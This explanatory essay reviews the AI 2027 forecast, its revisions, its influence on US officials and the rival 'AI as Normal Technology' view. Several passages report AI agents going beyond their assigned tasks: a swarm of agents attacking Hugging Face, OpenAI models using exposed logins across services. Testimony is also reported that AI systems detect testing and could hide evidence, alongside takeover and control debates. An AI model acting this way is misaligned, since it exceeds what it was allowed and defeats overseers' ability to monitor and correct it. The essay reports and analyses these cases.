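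The team expected doublings to speed up because AI would be doing part of the research and the recent trend was already faster than the old one. They also argued that, for people, the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. These are good reasons to expect some acceleration, but they don't show that the right figure is 15 percent.

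Lifland read titotal's article before publication and had released an improved model a few days earlier, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. Lifland defended the model as the least bad one available and argued that publishing it let others see where the dates came from and improve on them. Titotal thought people should not base decisions on a model without strong theoretical support or a good fit with past data, and some readers were already basing life decisions on this one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the criticism but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

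The team has since accepted much of the technical case against its timelines model. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to automated programming and experts disagree about the shape of the curve. Lifland added that he had never fully trusted the 2025 model. It gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, which he now thought looked more accurate. Titotal's objections don't show that AGI is far away, because they were to the reasoning behind the model, and a badly supported model can still give a roughly correct date.

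### Predictions and events

The team has graded its own predictions twice. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers the first year, and the August update covers the first half of 2026. Some of the clearer results are these:

| Prediction in AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
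| The leading company's sales reach a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
| AI automates much of programming in early 2026 | Broadly right |
| China starts merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
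| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on one index |

Like Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, AI 2027 forecast technology better than it forecast governments. The team found that most of its descriptions of 2025 were accurate, though some were easy to get right because they were already true in April 2025. It said its biggest error was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI, but wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey to measure this.

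The team estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace in February 2026 and at 70 to 90 percent in August. The February figure depended on the method, since averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75 percent. An error in a graph the team had published made a bigger difference. AI's progress on long programming tasks was slightly ahead of a typical path from the original model, but only two-thirds as fast as the graph's curve. A reader who remembered the graph would wrongly think the forecast was doing badly on this measure.

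Progress fell furthest behind the scenario in how much AI sped up AI research, on which the rest of the plot depends. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The AI 2027 team then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at that time, and its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as the scenario's starting level.

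AI incidents have been more alarming in reality than in the scenario. AI 2027 predicted no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a Google chatbot told a user to die. The team says one possible exception is "MechaHitler", the name Elon Musk's chatbot Grok gave itself in July 2025. In 2026 a swarm of about a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and nothing comparable happens in the scenario's 2026 chapters. Kokotajlo (2026) said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that the agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and did it anyway.

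### Eighteen months of revisions

The team moved its predicted dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. These revisions are easy to misread because the team also replaced its 2025 milestone, the superhuman coder, with the automated coder, which is slightly easier to reach. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up.

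| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians from 2028 to 2030; most likely years 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| September 2026 | AI that does the whole research process | Kokotajlo: about 50% by the end of 2028 |
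| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters: likely in 2027 |

The December 2025 estimate came from a new forecasting model, after a year in which progress had lagged behind the scenario. Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Newer models had kept up the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because of a measurement. If each doubling takes four months, that cut alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months.

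The August update added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The starting figure is uncertain. A METR study had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

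The older method based on time horizons and a second new one based on company revenue gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the team admitted that it might have unintentionally picked numbers that fitted its existing views.

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies had about a 50 percent chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. His median forecast in August had been November 2027, but that date was for automating programming alone, so the two forecasts were compatible. Both assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

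The largest revision came six weeks later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

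The team had good reason to change its mind after its model missed something this large, but the new dates are not much more reliable than the old ones. The biggest influence on them was a single report about one company, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. In August, Lifland's median date for automating just programming was January 2030. By November, he expected AI to do all of AI research at least two years before that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were now overreacting.

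## How AI 2027 reached officials and what they did with it

In May 2025, about seven weeks after AI 2027 was published, US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. There is no public evidence that the scenario changed any decision by him or another official. By September 2026 some members of Congress wanted to pause AI development altogether, but by then AI agents had broken into real companies' computers and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic to warn that AI could kill everyone.

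| Date | Episode | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Launch, podcasts and talks | A large audience, but no named official |
| May 2025 | Vance's interview in Rome | Read, and mentioned in passing |
| July 2025 | Popular video version | A large audience, but no named official |
| 2025 onwards | Tabletop exercises | Congressional staffers took part |
| September 2026 | Kokotajlo's Senate testimony | Senators heard the lead writer, who did not name AI 2027 in his opening statement |

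### From the launch to the vice president

On the day AI 2027 came out, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) urged everyone from policymakers to the general public to absorb the forecast. The endorsement was hardly independent, since Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, had founded the group. Kokotajlo and Alexander also discussed the scenario for more than two and a half hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Within a few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, 166,000 people had watched that interview and almost a million had visited the scenario's website.

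Some of the team's other appearances reached audiences closer to government. Kokotajlo went on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and he and Lifland spoke to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Team members also gave talks at Harvard, at OpenAI and at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington. Rodriguez and Cox, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, later said that millions had read AI 2027. The early figure counts website visits, and many visitors probably didn't finish a text that long.

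On 15 May, the New York Times published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), in which the columnist Ross Douthat questioned Kokotajlo. A few days later, Douthat interviewed Vance at the American embassy in Rome. Vance had talked to Pope Leo about AI that same day. Catholic World Report's *In new interview JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025) covered the Douthat interview on 21 May. Most of it was about immigration, but the blogger Mowshowitz reproduced Vance's comments on AI in *AI #117*.

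Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," and added that he had not listened to the podcast. He didn't give the paper's title, but Douthat's recent guest was Kokotajlo, so Vance almost certainly meant AI 2027. Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist, and moved on to another question. Vance's statement is good evidence that he read at least some of the scenario, but it doesn't show how he got it. A staff member may have passed it on, or he may have come across one of the earlier interviews.

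80,000 Hours released its video retelling of AI 2027 on YouTube in July 2025, too late to explain how the scenario first reached officials. Millions of people watched the video, and they may well have included congressional staff or the voters who write to them, but the size of the audience can't show whether they did.

Vance's other remarks suggest that he had not accepted the scenario's forecast, in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy and thought new technology usually makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. He pointed out that there are more bank tellers today than when banks introduced cash machines, and he expected AI to let truck drivers sleep more and earn more.

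He worried more about teenagers who might come to prefer chatbots to other people, and about what this would do to dating and marriage. He then described a world in which bank accounts are no longer safe and AI disrupts communications in space. He mentioned the paper immediately after this, so he may have connected it more with cyberattacks than with the loss of human control.

### What Vance took from the story

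Finally on this subject, Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if the US paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Readers of AI 2027 have argued about this answer ever since. One critic, in an online debate about the scenario, called it proof of complete failure. The critic argued that if the writers wanted the White House to take a pause seriously, they should not have built so much of the plot around a race with a Chinese company. Alexander's rewriting had made the story exciting, but the excitement came from the spies and the rivalry. The critic also objected that only an American AI turns out to be safe in the story, which makes AI safety and beating China look like the same goal. On this view, officials choosing between a pause and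 beating China will always reject the pause.

Another participant replied that AI 2027 did not invent the race. American officials had been thinking about competition with China for over a decade, and their normal response to any new technology was that the United States must lead. Given this history, the participant thought it remarkable for one piece of writing to result in a vice president not immediately dismissing a pause. Mowshowitz similarly read Vance as open to a pause if it was necessary and China joined in, and called this a better opening bid than he had expected.

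The transcript doesn't settle the argument, because Douthat asked about a pause and reminded Vance of the arms race in the same question. Vance's answer therefore shows how he weighed two ideas Douthat had just raised, but it is little evidence of which of them he remembered from the scenario.

In February 2025, Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. His later "I don't know" is a softer position, which gives the optimists some support. But the Paris remark was part of a prepared speech to foreign governments, and he said "I don't know" in a friendly interview, where people are usually less guarded.

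The plot of AI 2027 is also relevant to Vance's question about China. An official who remembered the Chinese offer in the race ending could have asked what China would want in exchange for a pause, and one who remembered America's reliance on its lead in the slowdown ending could have asked how large a lead makes it safe to stop. Vance asked only whether China would stop too, which an official who had never read the scenario might also have asked.

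Other early readers thought AI 2027 made China too weak. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained argued that it underestimated the chance of China matching or overtaking the United States, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that many people shared this doubt. The team also discussed the race with China in its publicity, spending about twelve minutes on it in the interview with Patel, slightly longer than on misalignment. At least some people in Washington probably took the story as a warning about losing the race. Whether most officials did is unknown, because nobody seems to have asked them.

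### Officials at the table

Participants in the tabletop exercises spend much longer with the story than podcast listeners do. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an afternoon in which a dozen people played through the scenario with a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months of the story. AI capabilities advanced at the speed given in AI 2027, and the players decided how their characters responded.

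Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI. He first rolled dice to determine its values, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values its developers want. A bad roll gave him an AI that would choose its own survival over the good of humanity whenever the two conflicted, though it wasn't evil. He tried to succeed as that character for the rest of the game, but admitted that a real superintelligence would make better plans.

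Rolling dice to set the AI's values is a sensible way to show that developers may not know what they have built. But the organisers decide which values each roll produces, so a player who ends the game more worried about misalignment has learned nothing about how likely it is. Players can learn other things, such as how little time a president has between decisions, or how much the president depends on the company for information.

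Congressional staffers have played the exercises, so people who advise lawmakers have spent hours with the scenario, which is roughly equivalent to reading it. Adler doesn't name the people at his table, but other organisers have been more specific about who attended. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. In July 2026, members of the House of Representatives took part in a simulated Taiwan crisis with AI-backed cyberattacks, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026).

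These other games are also a reason to be cautious about crediting AI 2027 with influence. A staffer who became worried about AI in 2026 might have played any of several games, which differ in their assumptions about how fast AI improves and who the enemy is.

### The Senate testimony

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. He did not name AI 2027 in his five-minute opening statement. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

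His argument still followed the scenario's plot. Once companies automate AI research, he said, people will go from managing AI employees to being like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, dependent on explanations written by those AIs to understand what is happening. He argued that misalignment would become harder to notice because AI systems increasingly detect when someone is testing them, researchers are losing the ability to follow the systems' reasoning, and the systems are becoming good enough at hacking to hide the evidence. He reminded the senators that he had predicted the second of these.

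Kokotajlo's evidence, however, came mainly from the attack on Hugging Face that summer. The agents had been through some alignment training and had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests. The researchers in AI 2027 have the same problem with Agent-4, but Kokotajlo could now point to an incident that had already happened, which is much harder for a sceptical senator to dismiss.

The first of his two recommendations was far more transparency. He said that there had been several rogue swarms of agents, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems, but that METR had been able to investigate only one incident, with six days on the premises. He compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park to look into one worker's death and being unable to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

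His second recommendation was to move computing power away from AI research. By the estimates he cited, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for research and development, and he suggested lowering that share to something like 10 percent. The companies could use the rest for safety research or to serve customers at lower prices. The cut would leave researchers with a fifth of the computing power they have now. If a company's total computing power tripled every year, its researchers would be back at today's level in about a year and a half, though still far behind where they would have been without the limit. The government would need to know what companies use their chips for, so this recommendation depends on the first.

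Neither proposal comes from AI 2027, which was presented as making no recommendations. The testimony therefore shows that the Senate was willing to hear a scenario writer, but it is weak evidence that the scenario had influence. The fame of AI 2027 probably helped Kokotajlo get the invitation. His time at OpenAI and public resignation would also have made him an attractive witness, and Hawley had his own reasons to hold the hearing. Earlier in September he had opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* links that decision to the attack and to the warning from the former Anthropic researcher.

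### Why Congress became alarmed in 2026

Some lawmakers were worried before either event. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that members were already talking about superintelligence at a House hearing in June 2025. In April 2026, members of a House subcommittee shared their fears at a roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), posted by Rep. Min's office, mentions fears of "destruction" in its headline, but the members' worries were varied, and few sounded like AI 2027. One member thought federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data, another asked about AI-made pornography that uses a real person's likeness, and a third feared that an AI would stop American forces from taking lethal action on moral grounds.

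In August, Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to the Speaker of the House to demand a hearing with the heads of technology companies. Gizmodo's *House Democrats want tech CEOs to testify under oath* reports that the letter said hacks by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta might be a "canary in the coal mine". *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, says OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four services. It adds that the same conduct by a human would be a felony.

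In 2025 the host of AI Explained said the AI Futures Project had underestimated how unhappy people would be about AIs that hack on their own. The project stood by its forecast that the public response would be limited. The letters and bills that followed these incidents in 2026 came from Congress, so they don't refute a forecast about the public, but they do suggest that the host had a point.

The largest reaction followed a warning from inside the industry. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on social media that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action.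 *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) also credits Coxon with getting lawmakers' attention, but neither article mentions AI 2027.

Pressure also came from within the AI companies, whose employees asked the government in the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* to support work on ways to slow automated AI development. Kokotajlo later told the senators at the hearing that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all accepted the need to "pace the frontier". Lawmakers may find these people harder to dismiss than a nonprofit's story because they are building the technology.

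Senators also had direct access to experts. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes an hour-long session planned for 16 September with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and Max Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*. If a senator left wanting a pause, it would be hard to say whether a story, an argument or Hinton's reputation had persuaded them.

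A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save other committees' staff from having to learn the subject. Support for an AI measure is therefore poor evidence that a lawmaker expects an AI catastrophe, let alone that they accept a particular account of one.

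### How to tell the causes apart

The content of the proposals is one place to look. If AI 2027 had shaped them, some might contain ideas that are hard to trace to anyone else, such as rules against AI reasoning that humans can't read. The proposals reported in September 2026 were mostly more general:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, wanted AI developers to build in a switch that lets a human shut a system down.
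- Sanders and Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wanted the government to certify new models through a new federal agency, with criminal penalties for companies.
- Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, proposed a special committee with members from both parties.
- Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune on a bill that, in Cruz's description, addresses catastrophic biological and nuclear threats.

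Gold's sources thought that only the last of these had a chance of passing before 2027. It is also among the least similar to AI 2027, where the danger comes from an AI that its developers can't control. Sanders's bill is closer to the scenario, but he could also draw on Hinton, Tegmark and Coxon. The influence of the 10 percent figure in Kokotajlo's testimony would be easier to trace. If a later bill limited the share of computing power that companies may use for AI research, Kokotajlo could reasonably claim to have influenced it.

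The timing of Congress's reaction is only limited evidence of whether AI 2027 influenced it. Congress reacted within days of Coxon's post and seventeen months after AI 2027, so the post was clearly the more immediate cause. But reporters covering a sudden reaction naturally look for the latest event, and a scenario could work slowly by making a later warning easier to believe. A staffer who had played the AI 2027 exercise in 2025 might have taken the Hugging Face attack more seriously because it resembled the start of the scenario. Coxon or the company leaders might also have read AI 2027 and passed on its ideas. These effects are plausible, but the public record would look the same if AI 2027 had had no effect.

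Private briefing notes and early drafts of bills could distinguish these possibilities by showing whether staff were using the scenario before the summer of 2026, and interviews could establish which members had read it. The exercises could provide a cleaner test. If more staffers apply than the 14 each exercise can take, the organisers could choose players by lottery, then compare what those chosen and those turned away believed, and what their offices did, over the following year. Because the groups would differ only by chance, events such as Coxon's resignation would affect both equally. No such comparison appears to exist, and the AI Futures Project would need to run many exercises before the groups were large enough to show a modest effect.

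One private funder has linked a decision to AI 2027. Alexander's grants programme gave $30,000 to help Bengusu Ozcan's team at the Center for Future Generations explain similar scenarios to policymakers in the European Union, and the announcement says that the reception of AI 2027 in the United States had encouraged the funders. Alexander had helped write AI 2027 and already agreed with its message. Its apparent success with American officials persuaded the programme to pay for more scenarios, although nobody had shown that AI 2027 had changed what those officials did.

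## AI as Normal Technology: the rival account and its hold on policy

The best-known rival to AI 2027 is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in the same month, April 2025. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society profoundly but over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly even when its capabilities advance fast. They describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities or a dated sequence of events.

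### Why new capabilities take decades to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor split technological change into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Application turns the method into a product. Adoption begins when people and firms decide to use the product, but wide use comes only after firms reorganise their work and, in some cases, lawmakers change the rules. Most of the economic effect comes in this last stage, so a laboratory breakthrough is a poor guide to next year's productivity. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

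Different things limit the speed of each stage. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar process of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because the cars practised on real roads, where mistakes can kill. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so AI has to learn it separately in each one.

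Adoption is slowest where errors are serious. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses. Even in ordinary office work, use can be light. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

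The argument depends least on invention. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research will speed up without limit, partly because researchers concentrate on popular ideas, but they think the economic effects would be gradual even if it did.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, replied in mid-2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most careful ones. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that such figures mix trivial and serious uses. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion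 on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger case on how slowly doctors will adopt AI, but the scenario in AI 2027 depends only on fast adoption by AI companies, the government and the armed forces. The companies face little regulation and know their own products well, so the slow adoption of hospital software is a poor guide to how fast they will use AI to do AI research.

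### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the right thing to measure is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Many takeover stories assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will achieve its goals. But modern humans can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools than their ancestors, though they are biologically much the same. If AI is another tool, the right comparison is between an AI and people who also have AI.

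Narayanan and Kapoor break the feared sequence into two steps: AI systems become so capable that they gain power, and then people lose control of them. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would try to prevent it. An organisation can give an AI access only to what a task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading in a market crash. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work.

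This part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view includes two testable predictions. They think AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI 2027 team sees no reason why human performance should be the limit. It points out that forecasting has improved a good deal since the 1980s, and that someone writing in 1980 might have taken the performance of professional pundits for the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant a biological limit, since people also improve with better tools and data.

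The AI 2027 team accepts that control methods work on AI of roughly human ability, and its slowdown ending relies on them. But it compares using them against a superintelligence to relying on ordinary internet security when Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, is after you. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can still supervise AI that is much better than they are at the work. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, supervisors would have AI to help them, but in AI 2027 the committee's AI adviser is the system the committee needs to check.

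### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for harm from any source, an approach they call resilience. They oppose most nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already too widespread for these limits to hold. They also argue that restrictions would leave a few companies in charge of AI, so a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone who relied on it.

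The two views lead to different policies in several areas:

| Policy question | If AI is normal technology | If takeoff is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research | Matters little, since harm comes mainly from use | Limit it, because a few months could decide the outcome |
| Open-weight models | Encourage them cautiously | Risky once they are capable enough |
| Main defence against misaligned AI | Protect the systems it could attack | Solve alignment before control fails |
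| Restrictions on chips and models | At best they buy a few months | A few months may be most of the time available |
| Audits and protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

The two sides disagree about whether a few months matter because their forecasts differ. The AI 2027 team estimated that AI would need about four months to get from superhuman programming to superhuman AI research. A four-month delay is trivial if society has decades to adapt, but it would double the time available in that part of the scenario.

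The conflict over open-weight models is smaller than it looks. The AI 2027 team called it a straw man to suggest that safety groups want to ban open models and leave the companies alone. The team expects the companies to build dangerous AI first, and would rather regulate the companies or negotiate treaties between countries. Kokotajlo's proposal to the Senate, which would cut the share of computing power that companies use for research, also avoids one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main objections. The cut would leave more computing power for customers, and so might speed up adoption.

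The two groups describe where they agree in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. The article grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. They also agree that if companies build and deploy such systems within the next decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

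They agree on a good deal of policy too. Both groups want governments to require transparency from AI companies about their safety measures, bring in independent auditors, protect whistleblowers, hire enough experts to follow the industry, and watch for companies making rapid AI progress in secret. They also think everyone should treat each AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it from controlling critical systems on its own. An official could adopt all of this without deciding who is right about takeoff.

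### Who took up the view

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that is close to the normal technology view in one respect, its opposition to restrictions. Goldman (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, produced the plan with Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, and that it had more than 90 recommendations for speeding up AI development and keeping America ahead. At the launch, Vance warned against regulating "ourselves to death". The next month, according to Fortune (2025), Sacks called fears of malevolent AI deeply misguided and fears of job losses overhyped.

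No White House official is known to have cited the essay, and Sacks had his own reasons for opposing restrictions. He wanted to win a race with China, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor find talk of such a race "shrill". They also want safety regulation, stronger welfare programmes, and taxes on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. Their analysis leaves out military AI. The AI 2027 team objected that the military is central to any arms race, and the omission matters for officials such as Vance, whose answer about a pause was entirely about China.

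The administration's position became less clear in 2026. In January Sacks was still warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, as Bove (2026) reported in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. By May there were rumours of an executive order on testing models before release, and of a licensing scheme for AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan discussed both in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and added that the government had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. They considered voluntary testing fairly mild, but they had argued against licensing. Krishnan left his post in June, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials' ties to industry.

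The essay's influence is easier to document outside government. Narayanan presented it at a World Bank conference, and Kapoor debated Lifland at an event that MacKenzie announced in *Live Debate* for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, a report on global security, used "normal technology" and "autonomous power" as its two main ways of looking at AI. In July Brian Jackson argued in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, that resilience should be a core part of national strategy, though he may well have reached that position independently. These are signs that policy analysts found the idea useful, but, as with AI 2027, nobody has identified a government decision that the essay changed.

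Officials who liked the view could also adopt only the easier half of it. Leaving AI companies alone requires no action from a government, while resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that the federal government had still taken no concrete action even on the measures that both camps support. They blamed slow and overcomplicated policymaking, which makes a single presidential order look attractive by comparison.

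### An account without a plot

The AI 2027 team has repeatedly asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and considers their lack of a scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that 2027 will look much like 2025, and that forecasting by scenario makes sense only to people who already share the AI 2027 team's assumptions. They think AI's social effects depend on human choices that nobody can foresee. As evidence, they cite Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, whose predictions were much better about technology than about society.

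Their essay has nevertheless found many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor call it the most influential thing either of them had done, and say the New York Times ran three opinion articles discussing it in depth within about a month. Their newsletter had over 75,000 readers by July 2026, according to the announcement of Narayanan's talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). In October, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduced the essay as "extremely influential". But in 2025 Prospect described it as "much less hyped" than AI 2027, which had reached the vice president.

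*AI as Normal Technology* probably also reached more people because AI 2027 came out. Narayanan and Kapoor credit lucky timing for the essay's success, and the New Yorker was among the publications that presented the two works as a pair. Journalists with a frightening story need an opposing view, and the essay offered one.

The essay has a memorable title instead of a plot, and the title brings its own problems. A legal scholar writing for Jotwell thought it could become a catchphrase and predicted that people would misunderstand it, though constructively. Interest in the essay rose in August 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) objects to the word "normal" as a critic of AI in schools.

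"AI as Normal Technology" has no plot, and an official may notice this most when deciding what to do next. "AI 2027" describes a theft in February 2027 that better security might prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor could write something similar without giving up their view, such as a story about a town whose hospital and power company both stop working because they rely on the same AI model. This would be an exploratory scenario, so it wouldn't need to predict anything. It would also show a mayor what resilience would cost and who would have to pay for it.

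### Capabilities and adoption in late 2026

Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in November 2026. A year earlier, both groups had agreed in their joint statement that AI would probably still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. Although a mathematician took part in the proof, that expectation already looks much too cautious.

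The proof is weaker evidence against the normal technology view itself. Mathematics is more like chess than driving in that it has few of the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Mathematicians don't need road tests or clinical trials, and a computer can check a proof.

AI research is a harder test for Narayanan and Kapoor, because faster AI research is what makes takeoff fast. They helped to run an experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), that gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents dropped promising ideas after testing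 them on poor data, and stopped after spending less than half of one of their budgets.

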